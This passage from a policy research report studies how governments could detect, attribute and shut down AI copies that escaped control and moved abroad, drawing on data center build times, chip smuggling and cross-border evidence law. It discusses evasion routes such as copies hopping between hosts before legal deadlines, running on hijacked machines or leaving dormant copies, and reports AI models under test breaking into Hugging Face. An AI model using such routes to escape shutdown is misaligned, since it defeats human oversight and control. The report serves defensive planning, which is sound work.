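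Sites take much longer to reach full size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of two to two and a half years from land clearing to one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear power plant. Completion dates also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Later images and company filings suggest that Colossus 2 reached that capacity between April and mid-June, and Epoch AI moved its date for Abilene's last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

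These are some of the largest and best-funded projects in the world, so an ordinary developer would probably take longer.

### Site, building, chips and network

Finding a site and getting permission to build on it is the hardest stage to measure, because most of the work happens before anyone announces a project. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, leaves early planning out of its figures for this reason, though early planning can add years. Colt, a data center company, took six years to go from buying land in Mumbai to operating a 100-megawatt data center there. The study's usual count, from announcement or the start of construction, gives about three and a half years for Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai.

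Governments can also delay the start of construction. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories" program in June 2025, and a year later nobody had started building. France has tried to shorten this stage by preparing sites in advance.

Constructing a data center's building usually takes less time than getting electricity to it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that builders need 18 to 24 months for the shell in most American markets. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, was much faster. It began vertical construction on the first two buildings in September 2024, with thousands of people working around the clock, and announced 12 months later that both were running. The energy research firm Cleanview dates the first completed shell to December 2024, about three months after work on it began.

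Installing the chips takes a few months. Oracle began delivering server racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the first building was full by late September, with about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch AI also allows three months for fitting out a finished building at Horinger.

Getting the chips can take longer than installing them because of the chip shortage and export rules. Reported agreements suggest that the owners of Stargate UAE can acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, filling a very large site would take several years even if the building and power were ready.

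The 150 days that Epoch AI allows after the roof is finished include building the network inside the data center. An AI that works in text needs only a small external connection. If 20,000 servers ran a million copies and each server wrote 10,000 tokens a second, together they would send about 6.4 gigabits per second. One 10-gigabit connection could carry that, so a site near an existing fiber line wouldn't need a new line for this traffic.

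### Waiting for electricity

Time to power is the wait between a developer's request for electricity and its delivery to the site. Lovely, citing the property company JLL, puts the American average at four years, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years on average. During this time the utility studies whether its grid can handle the load, plans upgrades, gets approvals, buys equipment and builds lines and substations. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive.

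American utilities built few new power lines and plants between 2000 and 2023 because demand for electricity grew little, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. They were therefore out of practice when data centers, electric vehicles and new factories all needed power at once. Power plants that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation.

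The four-year wait for power and Abilene's 16 months from land clearing to operation are counted from different starting points, since a developer can request electricity long before clearing any land. Builders in a hurry also choose sites that already have some power. Abilene had a 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022, which Epoch AI considers sufficient for the first two buildings. A newcomer who can choose any site in a country may therefore wait much less than the average, but such sites are limited and other companies are looking for them.

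Developers can also generate electricity on site, usually by burning natural gas. Crusoe ordered its first turbines for Abilene in December 2024, applied for an air permit the next month, and finished 360 megawatts of generating capacity in January 2026. That took 13 months, less than a third of the average wait for a grid connection.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes 18 months to start operating with on-site power and 30 months with grid power. The 20 projects they analyzed averaged 13 and 25 months, but they raised both figures because connection queues have grown and the sample probably favored unusually fast projects. One project in the sample, the first Colossus, ran turbines before it had formal air permits.

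Developers who build power plants on site also have to wait for equipment. Industry analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but their supply is tightening too. OpenAI and its partners have relied more than any other AI company on building their own power plants. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that their sites are now taking longer than competitors', despite the quick start at Abilene.

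Another option is a connection that the utility may interrupt when the grid is strained. AI copies that could pause for a few hours or send their work elsewhere might tolerate interruptions more easily than a hospital or factory would.

### Which countries build fastest

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a large operator would take to open a 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries. The United Arab Emirates would be fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Most of the others would take two to three years, including the United Kingdom at 34 months, but South Korea would take 40 months and Germany 42. Each figure averages projects with grid power and projects with on-site power, and they assume another year before the whole data center is running.

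The estimates are partly subjective. The researchers looked for comparable projects, gave more weight to recent and well-documented ones, and adjusted for grid conditions in each country. They have moderate to high confidence in the American figure and less in the others. The Emirati figure leaves out the effects of the war with Iran. The study's two war scenarios add six months or a year, and either would put the UAE behind the United States.

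Much of the difference in speed between countries comes from the electricity grid. Officials in the UAE can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, while Germany has one of the most congested grids in Europe. In parts of the United Kingdom, a grid connection can take five years or more.

A rich AI population would have trouble getting capacity sooner by spending more, because companies already spend heavily on speed and the remaining delays are mostly ones that money alone has not removed. According to the study, a year's delay costs the owner of an American data center of this size about $550 million, so the owner should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of electricity to open a year sooner.

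### When China's Bitcoin miners left

The best evidence about moving machines comes from Bitcoin mining. Miners earn new coins by running specialized computers that repeat a calculation to secure the currency's records. China's share of the world's mining power fell from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021.

China's cabinet launched a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in late May 2021, according to Inquirer's *US becomes largest bitcoin mining center as China ban bites*. The computing power of the worldwide Bitcoin network fell by 38 percent in June, according to data collected at Cambridge and reported in Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021). It reached its low on June 27. By December 21, about six months later, it was almost back to its earlier level, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and in February 2022 it set a new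 record.

| Country | Share in April 2021 | Share in August 2021 | Share in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The network took six months to replace the lost capacity, but many of the original machines may never have left China. Miners in other countries supplied some of the replacement, and the United States had been expanding quickly before the ban. China returned to second place in September, too suddenly for new construction to explain it. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept working there secretly, using proxy services to hide where their internet traffic came from. They think these miners at first appeared to be abroad, and later grew confident enough to use proxies inside China. Proxy use also makes the shares in the table less certain.

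The network regained part of its lost computing power in July and August, and Rauchs takes this as a sign that some Chinese equipment was already working overseas. The best-prepared miners apparently took two or three months to move.

These miners had practice moving their machines. Every year, many trucked them from Xinjiang, where they used coal power, to Sichuan for the rainy season's cheap hydroelectricity. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs 2021) found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent during the 2020 rainy season.

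Kazakhstan welcomed cryptocurrency miners but quickly reached the limit of what it could host, and in well under a year it went from seeing them as an opportunity to seeing them as a problem. Its mining power peaked in October 2021, then power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop for a time. The government raised taxes on mining and began pursuing unregistered miners.

### Why AI servers are harder to rehouse

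A typical mining machine of that period was about the size of a shoebox, used around 3 kilowatts and cooled itself with fans. It ran independently of other machines and needed little more than electricity and a slow internet connection, so its owner could put it in a warehouse.

An existing data center could have plenty of floor space and still lack the power and cooling to run a modern AI rack. The rack is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 Nvidia chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Ordinary data centers commonly provide about 10 kilowatts per rack and cool the room with air. The AI rack needs liquid flowing through metal plates on its chips, and equipment outside the building to get rid of the heat.

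Older servers are easier to place. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 12 kilowatts including cooling, so an ordinary data center might be able to run one in place of a full rack of other machines.

Moving a large set of AI servers to a suitable building that already has power would probably take three to five months, mostly for installation. This estimate adds a few weeks of packing and shipping to the three months Epoch AI allows for fitting out a building. Without such a building, the owner would face the same construction times as any other builder.

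### How quickly smugglers move chips

The miners exported their machines openly, but hardware also crosses borders illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many reached China anyway, using two methods that should give similar results.

The first method starts from chips that went missing outside China. Court cases and news investigations describe diversions of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had probably found about a quarter of the total, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

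The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers that reporters had found by the amount each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the methods to reach the estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, an average of 40,000 a month, up from about 13,000 a month in 2024. At the 2025 pace, they would need four months to bring in the 160,000 H100-equivalents that a million AI copies might use. Because the 2025 estimate is uncertain, it could take anywhere from six weeks to ten months. The number of chips smuggled into China in 2025 was nearly three times the number that Stargate UAE's owners can reportedly acquire in a year.

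American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. At the average value of the chips in the case, that would be roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents through a single scheme in about two months.

A new host country might not match this pace. China had dozens of sellers, many eager buyers, data centers with spare power, and smuggling networks that had been growing for more than a year. The figures also count chips when they arrive, so they exclude the time needed to install them. Still, the figures suggest that export controls would slow a determined host by months rather than years if it already had electricity and buildings.

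### What AI labor could speed up

AI could do much of the work that comes before construction, such as searching for sites with spare grid capacity, designing buildings and preparing permit applications, and it could help utilities with their studies. American power plants applying to join the grid in 2024 waited a median of 30 months for approval, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and plants then took another 35 months to begin operating. Even if AI eliminated the wait for approval, almost three years of other work would remain.

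Developers can't gain much from AI unless the utility and the permitting office use it too. Even a perfect application submitted a month early has to wait behind the others, and the queue may grow if every developer can produce applications easily.

Physical work is harder to speed up. Crews at Abilene already worked day and night, and installing racks takes only a few months, so better planning might save only weeks there. The long waits for transformers and large turbines come from limited factory capacity and, for transformers, a shortage of skilled workers. Robots could eventually relieve that shortage, but someone would first have to build the robots and expand the factories. For the next few years, a host government could probably save more time by moving a project to the front of the queue for power and equipment than by giving the project's developers better AI.

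## How has the law dealt with data that moves between countries?

American courts faced a small version of the relocation problem in 2016 and 2017, when Google refused to hand over some suspects' files because the files were, or might be, on foreign servers. Judges ordered Google to produce them anyway, because its employees in the United States could retrieve them wherever they were stored. The United States wrote that principle into law in 2018, and similar EU rules have applied since August 2026. The EU took more than ten years to introduce its rules, which give a company ten days to answer an order, or eight hours in an emergency. Both sets of rules work only if a court can find someone who controls the data.

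### Google's moving files

On August 2, 2016, Thomas Rueter, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, issued a warrant for three Google accounts that the FBI linked to a fraud. Two weeks later a colleague issued another warrant in a case about stolen trade secrets. The crimes were domestic, and the suspects and victims all lived in the United States.

Google handed over the data it could confirm was on American servers and withheld the rest. *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (Rueter, 2017) explains that Google's network split some files into pieces, kept the pieces in different countries, and moved them automatically to make its services faster and more reliable. A file could therefore change countries after the government applied for a warrant but before it served the warrant on Google. Google said that for some services it could not tell where a file was at a given moment.

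A similar dispute arose in California over a warrant dated June 30, 2016. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In the Matter of the Search of Content* (2017), Google produced no email for two accounts because all of it was abroad. For the other accounts, it gave investigators the messages without the attachments because it couldn't confirm that those were in the United States.

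Only one team at Google could retrieve users' messages for a court, and everyone on it worked in the United States. A data center abroad might have held only fragments of a message, and prosecutors described a single fragment as "a useless piece of coded gibberish," so a foreign government probably could not have helped much by letting the FBI into the building.

### The Microsoft ruling

Google had routinely complied with warrants for data stored abroad until July 2016, when a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft in a case over the contents of an email account kept in Dublin. Microsoft stored most customers' data in the region they said they lived in, without checking, so a suspect in Ohio could presumably have put an account in Ireland by picking Ireland from a menu.

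The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and everyone agreed that Congress had not done so here. The judges therefore had to decide whether this warrant was a domestic or a foreign use of the statute. Under Supreme Court precedent, that depends on where the conduct relevant to the statute's main purpose takes place. The appeals court ruled against the government because it decided that the statute's main purpose was to protect users' privacy, and that Microsoft would invade the customer's privacy in Dublin, where it would access the messages.

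One of the three judges, Gerard Lynch, agreed with the result but thought the case was very close. The customer was probably Irish, and Lynch would have seen the case differently if the government had wanted an American resident's emails, "accessible at the push of a button in Redmond," where Microsoft has its headquarters. In January 2017 the court's active judges split four to four on whether to rehear the case, so the ruling stood, but it didn't bind courts in Pennsylvania or California.

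On February 3, 2017, Rueter ruled against Google, even though he accepted for the sake of argument that the statute was about privacy. He reasoned that copying a file from a foreign server doesn't take it away from its owner, and that Google moved customers' files between data centers all the time without telling them. The invasion of privacy would happen in Pennsylvania, where an FBI agent would read the files. Rueter also doubted that the order would offend another country, since Google couldn't say which country that would be.

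The California court reasoned that Google was in its district and that the warrant required the company to disclose data from the only place where its staff could retrieve it. The court also noted that Microsoft had stored data based on the customer's stated location, while Google had used an algorithm to spread files across locations for efficiency.

These were easy cases on their facts, because every person and crime in the Pennsylvania cases was American. A judge might have hesitated over a foreign customer whose own country protected the data. The Pennsylvania order still took six months from the first warrant, and the California order almost ten months from the warrant there. Even a court with full power over a company may need most of a year to use it if the company has a good legal argument.

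### Ten months for an email

The older way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to collect it. Prosecutors told Rueter that this couldn't work with Google's network because they didn't know which country to ask, and the data might have moved by the time they found out.

Even when data doesn't move, the procedure takes months. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the average wait at 10 months, according to the R Street Institute (2018). Stanford CIS (2015) cites a United Nations study in which most countries reported median times of about 150 days, and adds that British requests could take up to 13 months. The Council of Europe oversees the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. It surveyed 36 parties to the treaty and three observer states, and concluded in December 2014 that 6 to 24 months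 appeared to be normal.

These figures are rough, since the Council found that detailed statistics did not exist. They may also make the procedure look better than it was, because investigators abandoned many requests and an average of completed requests would leave those out.

Most of the delay comes from the number of offices involved. An investigator writes the request, and a central authority, often the justice ministry, checks it, has it translated if necessary and sends it abroad. Its foreign counterpart checks the request again under local law and passes it to a prosecutor, who may need a court order before the police can collect the data. The data returns through the same offices, and a request with a mistake may have to go through them again.

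Translating requests adds more delay. Germany, Japan and Spain generally required requests in their own languages, and many officials complained that translations were slow and poor. Armenia and Belgium described situations in which the foreign state wouldn't act without detailed evidence that investigators could get only from that state. Six countries reported that data was sometimes gone by the time anyone tried to collect it.

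The Budapest Convention partly addresses this last problem. A state can ask another to have data preserved immediately and send the full request later. This can prevent an email account from being deleted, but only if investigators know where to send the request.

### Orders sent straight to the company

The US Supreme Court had already heard the Microsoft case when Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018, and the justices then dismissed the case as moot. Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control," wherever it stores it.

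About a year later, Richard W. Downing, a senior Justice Department official, defended the Act to a European audience (*Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard W. Downing Delivers Remarks*). He said that it gave the United States no new power and restored what had been normal practice before the Microsoft ruling. He added that Britain, France, Ireland and several other countries claimed the same authority over providers on their own territory. Downing was there to calm critics, but the principle is old. In a 1983 case about the commodity trader Marc Rich's company, an American appeals court wrote that "the test for production of documents is control, not location."

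The Act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's companies. The agreements remove legal obstacles to answering these orders. They cover only serious crimes, and are open only to countries that meet standards on human rights and the rule of law. The first, with Britain, took effect in October 2022, and one with Australia followed in January 2024.

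The EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state send an order to a provider in another. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, the provider must produce the data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days and extend that by 30. Where the data is stored does not decide whether an order applies, and a company that fails to comply can face a penalty of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). Ireland will be at the center of the system because so many large technology companies operate there, according to The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026).

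The regulation has applied since August 18, 2026, everywhere in the EU except Denmark, but many countries weren't ready. In March the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not fully passed the national laws required by an accompanying directive, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes significant gaps in the Netherlands. Loupia's *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (2026) reports that in late September French magistrates were still asking their government for the law they needed to issue the new orders. In an emergency, a German judge could by then demand data within eight hours, while a French judge still had to use the old procedures.

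| Reform | Start of the count | First application | Time to make rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act, orders to providers under US jurisdiction | December 2013, US review group reports 10-month delays | March 2018 | 4 years 3 months |
| CLOUD Act, first agreement with another country | December 2013 | October 2022 | 8 years 10 months |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | March 2016, ministers call for faster access | August 2026 | 10 years 5 months |

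The European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023) cites as part of its background a statement that ministers made two days after the Brussels terrorist attacks. Counting from that statement, the Commission took about two years to propose the regulation, and the EU institutions negotiated for another five. They signed it on July 12, 2023, according to EUR-Lex, and gave companies and governments three more years to prepare.

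Congress acted much faster once it had a court ruling to correct, passing the CLOUD Act 20 months after the Microsoft decision. This was probably because it only had to clarify US law for companies already under US jurisdiction. Agreements with other countries took years longer, as they had for tax.

The time it takes to apply the rules has fallen far more than these long negotiations might suggest. Ten days is about a thirtieth of ten months, and eight hours is about a nine-hundredth. But the deadlines are new, and they start when the company receives the order, so they exclude the investigation before it. Companies may also take longer than the legal limit, especially if they object.

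### A data haven on a sea fort

HavenCo took the opposite approach and looked for a place where no government could give it orders. In 2000 it opened a data center on Sealand, a British wartime fort about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates had occupied the fort in 1967 and declared it an independent country, though no state recognized it. HavenCo banned child pornography, spam and hacking but would host almost anything else, and it told customers that foreign court orders had no force there.

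It attracted only about a dozen customers, most of them gambling sites, and shut down in 2008. Britain never had to raid it.

The Sealand fort was a poor refuge from the start. Britain had extended its territorial waters from 3 to 12 nautical miles in 1987, which put the fort inside them. Fuel, equipment and staff had to come from elsewhere, and the servers reached the internet through companies on land, which a government could have ordered to disconnect them.

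Most potential customers also had little to gain, because they lived in ordinary countries and took payments through ordinary banks. A court that could jail a website's owner could order the owner to fetch the data from Sealand, just as judges ordered Google to fetch files from its foreign servers. Law professor James Grimmelmann adds in his history of the company, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), that escaping other governments left it with no protection from Sealand's. The Bates family took over the business after falling out with Ryan Lackey, a founder who left in 2002. Sealand had no independent court where Lackey or a customer could challenge the family.

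HavenCo is weak evidence about what a real state could offer, because a country with its own power stations, banks and army could protect a data center much better than the Bates family. But customers who lived in other countries would still be subject to those countries' laws.

### Companies that control AI

The principle in the Google cases is easy to apply to an AI that a company runs. Suppose an American company keeps a model in Dublin and Singapore and manages it from Seattle. A US court can order the company to hand over the model's records from either place, and could still do so if the company moved the workload to Brazil.

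The same approach may work with the companies that run data centers. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call these operators "jurisdictional hooks," because a state can make a legal claim on its own companies wherever they work. They collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value. They could not identify any operator for 36 percent of the value, so the figure is rough. Operators could keep records of what their customers run, check the customers' promises and carry out a government's restrictions.

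Obtaining evidence is easier than stopping a program, however. Investigators need only one copy of an email, while a government that wants to stop an AI has to deal with every running copy and any saved weights that someone could use to restart it. The e-Evidence Regulation covers only data that a provider already has when the order arrives, for a specific crime that has already taken place, and it doesn't require providers to decrypt anything. A judge would need some other law to order an emergency shutdown.

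A company can also deliberately give up control of data. In 2015 Microsoft announced a German cloud service to reassure customers who worried about American warrants. A subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom would control access to customers' data, and Microsoft couldn't retrieve it without the subsidiary's permission. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021, so demand for this protection was apparently limited. But an AI company could copy the arrangement by giving a foreign partner the only keys to its weights, and a court would then have to reach the partner.

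### Several governments, one data center

More than one state can claim control over the same AI service. Suppose a Chinese cloud company runs a data center in Zambia and rents servers there to a French company, whose AI serves customers in Germany. Zambia has authority over the building, China over the cloud company and France over the company renting the servers, and Germany can regulate a service offered to people there. Richardson and colleagues point out that such a claim becomes real control only if the state can enforce it, the company cooperates or an agreement supports it.

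One country may order a company to hand over data that another country's law forbids it to release. EU privacy law restricts companies from sending personal data abroad merely because a foreign court asks for it, and China forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A company facing such a conflict will probably obey the government that can do it more harm. UBS faced one in 2009, until the American and Swiss governments reached a settlement. CLOUD Act agreements settle such conflicts in advance, but only between states that already trust each other. A state sheltering an AI from the United States would be unlikely to sign one.

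### Copies that no one controls

Google's files constantly crossed borders but stayed under Google's control. AI copies that escaped human control might also move from one hosting company to another, and an order to the first company would be useless once they had left. If each move took 20 minutes, copies could in theory move 24 times before an eight-hour deadline, although they would need available chips and a working account at every stop.

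A court could still give orders to whoever owned the machines at the time. A cloud company can switch off a server without knowing who its customer is or whether the customer is human. But the owner of a hijacked computer may not know that an AI is running on it, and a court can't send an order to thousands of owners it hasn't identified. There would be no other obvious recipient, since the developer may have lost control of the weights or published them years earlier.

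Lawmakers can sometimes require a company to name someone who will receive legal orders. Under the e-Evidence rules, providers that serve Europeans must name an office or representative in the EU for this purpose, even if they have no other presence there. Governments could ask the same of anyone who runs AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes a responsible person for every authorized copy. Companies accept such duties because they want European customers. AI copies that sold their work openly might accept them for the same reason, but copies that ran on stolen computing power would have no reason to register.

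## How quickly could authorities find and stop AI copies that had moved abroad?

Authorities could probably stop AI copies abroad within days of noticing them, if the copies were in a known data center and the host government wanted them gone. If the host government was unwilling, it could take months or years. Microsoft cut off services to an Indian oil refiner within ten days of the EU sanctioning the company in July 2025, but restored them two days after an Indian court took up the case. Even with everyone's cooperation, nobody knows how to prove that no copy of a model remains.

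The response has five stages. Someone has to notice the copies, and investigators have to work out what they are and who, if anyone, is behind them. A government then has to decide what to do, and someone in the host country has to switch the copies off. Finally, officials have to check that none are left.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the shutdown into containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, and neutralization, which removes the threat before containment ends. An AI that resisted shutdown might leave dormant copies on other devices, and these copies could start running again once the emergency measures ended.

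### Noticing the copies

OpenAI models under test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between July 11 and 13, 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, and linked it to the break-in the next day.

This is a single case, and in one respect an easy one, because the models ran on OpenAI's own systems. If copies ran on rented servers abroad, the developer might have no records to examine, and the cloud company might see only a paying customer. Copies that did ordinary paid work and harmed no one could go unnoticed indefinitely. Many Chinese Bitcoin miners apparently stayed hidden for months after the 2021 ban, although their machines used a lot of electricity.

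Governments also haven't agreed on what to look for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs that an AI is escaping control. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Openly published models are even harder to monitor because people can run and modify them without telling the developer.

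### Working out who is responsible

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organization, about a cyberattack of unknown origin. RAND ran it four times with 50 participants in all, who played the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, an attack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are spreading around the world.

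The players' plans depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese military action around Taiwan. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so the players wanted a much faster way to identify the attacker.

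The week's wait was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution takes. The players' reactions are more useful because they suggest that uncertainty about the attacker can delay a decision even when everyone considers it urgent.

Some steps make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and protecting military communications. A government could take these immediately while it continues investigating. Switching off a suspicious program on a rented server might be another.

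### Telling the government

A government may first hear about escaped copies from the company that developed them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines that apply to AI developers in several places.

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
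| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. These deadlines don't make a company notice an incident sooner. They also don't help if someone else is running a stolen or openly published model, because the developer may never hear about the incident.

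Once a government has the report, it has to decide whether the incident is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this, and AI companies' published safety policies don't approach the question consistently. Officials might therefore spend the first day or two arguing about how serious the problem is.

The freeze on Russia's reserves is probably the best evidence of how fast several governments can decide something together. It took them four days, after months of contact between officials. They might need longer for an unfamiliar problem they had never discussed. One government dealing with one cloud company could be much quicker.

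### Cutting off a customer

On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other software. Rediff (2025) dates the suspension to July 28, but the Delhi High Court issued notice of Nayara's lawsuit over the suspension that same day, so Microsoft may have acted earlier.

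Nayara said Microsoft was blocking its access to its own data and to software it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Microsoft restored everything at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the court hearing. The court closed the case but allowed Nayara to come back if the problem recurred.

An administrator can disable an account in minutes, so Microsoft presumably spent most of the ten days or less working out what the EU's sanctions required. Neither India nor the United States had imposed these sanctions, but the EU could disrupt a company in India because Microsoft also does business in Europe. India's courts could press Microsoft because it does business in India too.

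Nayara was a large, well-known customer that did not move and used ordinary office software, so the case is only a rough guide to AI copies. It suggests that a provider can act quickly against a customer it can identify, but that its decision may not last if a government or court supports the customer.

A customer that loses its host can also struggle to find another. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site. Parler had the right to move, but it had trouble finding a company willing to host it and was offline for about five weeks. AI copies with a bad reputation could have the same trouble if cloud companies shared information about them.

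If the host cooperates, the rest is simple. The police or a regulator would give the data center's operator the account name or server addresses, and staff would disable the account or disconnect the machines. An operator could probably do this within hours. The EU expects similar speed from providers when it gives them eight hours to hand over data in an emergency, although that law doesn't cover shutdowns.

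The operator should save a copy of the program and its records before wiping the machines, because the records may be the only evidence of where else the AI sent its weights. Players in the RAND exercise also wanted to capture versions of the rogue AI to understand it and trace its origin.

### When the host refuses

If the host government wants to keep the copies running, other states have to find someone else to pressure. If an American company operates the data center, it might be able to lock its customer out remotely. But the host could order the company's local staff to keep the machines running, or seize the building and put its own engineers in charge. Installed chips ordinarily keep working without authorization from their manufacturer.

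Outside governments could then refuse to supply new chips and spare parts, impose sanctions, or threaten force. Financial pressure on Switzerland's banks took between eight months and about five years to work, and Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sanctions. A country hosting the AI might give in sooner if it had few other sources of income, or never if it considered the AI essential to its security.

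Military force would be faster, but only against a data center whose location was known. Iran's drones disabled Amazon data centers within minutes, yet customers with copies in other countries kept operating. Barnett argues that any international restrictions on AI would need credible deterrence, including military action in extreme cases. He expects governments worried enough to restrain their own AI to be willing to follow through against others. That seems plausible if they agree about the danger, but a government that restrained its AI mainly to satisfy an ally might be less willing to bomb another country's data center.

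### Copying leaves the original in place

Moving an AI to another country means copying its weights to a computer there, and the original stays where it was unless someone deletes it. AI copies that move from Ireland to Brazil may therefore end up in both countries. If Brazilian authorities then shut down the copies in Brazil, that would not show them whether any remain in Ireland or went elsewhere on the way.

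Barnett argues that even tamper-proof records of a model's training wouldn't prove that its developer had deleted every copy. Someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical traces of the chips' activity, such as changes in power use, and the records wouldn't show this. Such extraction would be easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer has access to the hardware.

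Authorities are in a slightly better position if a developer has shared the weights with only a few people. They might stop those people from passing the weights on, although they would struggle to confirm that nobody already had. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, authorities can no longer stop them from spreading.

A missed copy matters because it can be copied again. Suppose authorities stopped 99 percent of a million copies, leaving 10,000. If the number of remaining copies doubled every day, it would reach a million again in just under a week. But at 50 copies per server, they would need another 19,800 servers with free chips, and owners would now be checking their machines. A shortage of chips could therefore limit the number of copies even if authorities never found them all.

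### Watching the chips instead of the files

Barnett's plan for restraining AI focuses on hardware because weights are useless without suitable chips. Governments would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centers that inspectors could monitor, and would track new chips from the factory onward. They would use monitoring equipment to check that nobody used the chips for forbidden training. The plan is easier to carry out while most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers.

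The plan works best if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, because the many chips needed for training are hard to hide. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, and Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult. The plan therefore seems better suited to preventing an AI population than to removing one.

Governments can still shrink a population of copies, because chips are concentrated. A million copies would need so much hardware that most would have to run in data centers that authorities can find. If every host cooperated, officials could shut down most of them within days of deciding to. However, a hundred copies could stay hidden for years.

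If governments didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off or disconnect them, and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This is much easier to check than whether someone has deleted a file, but it also stops any useful work the chips were doing.

Inspectors would also need access to places that governments prefer to keep secret. Some AI chips are probably in military data centers, and a state would have to convince its rivals that it wasn't hiding more. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Model weights are harder to count than missiles, but chips are physical objects, and inspectors can at least look for the power and cooling that large numbers of them need.

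### Measures of last resort

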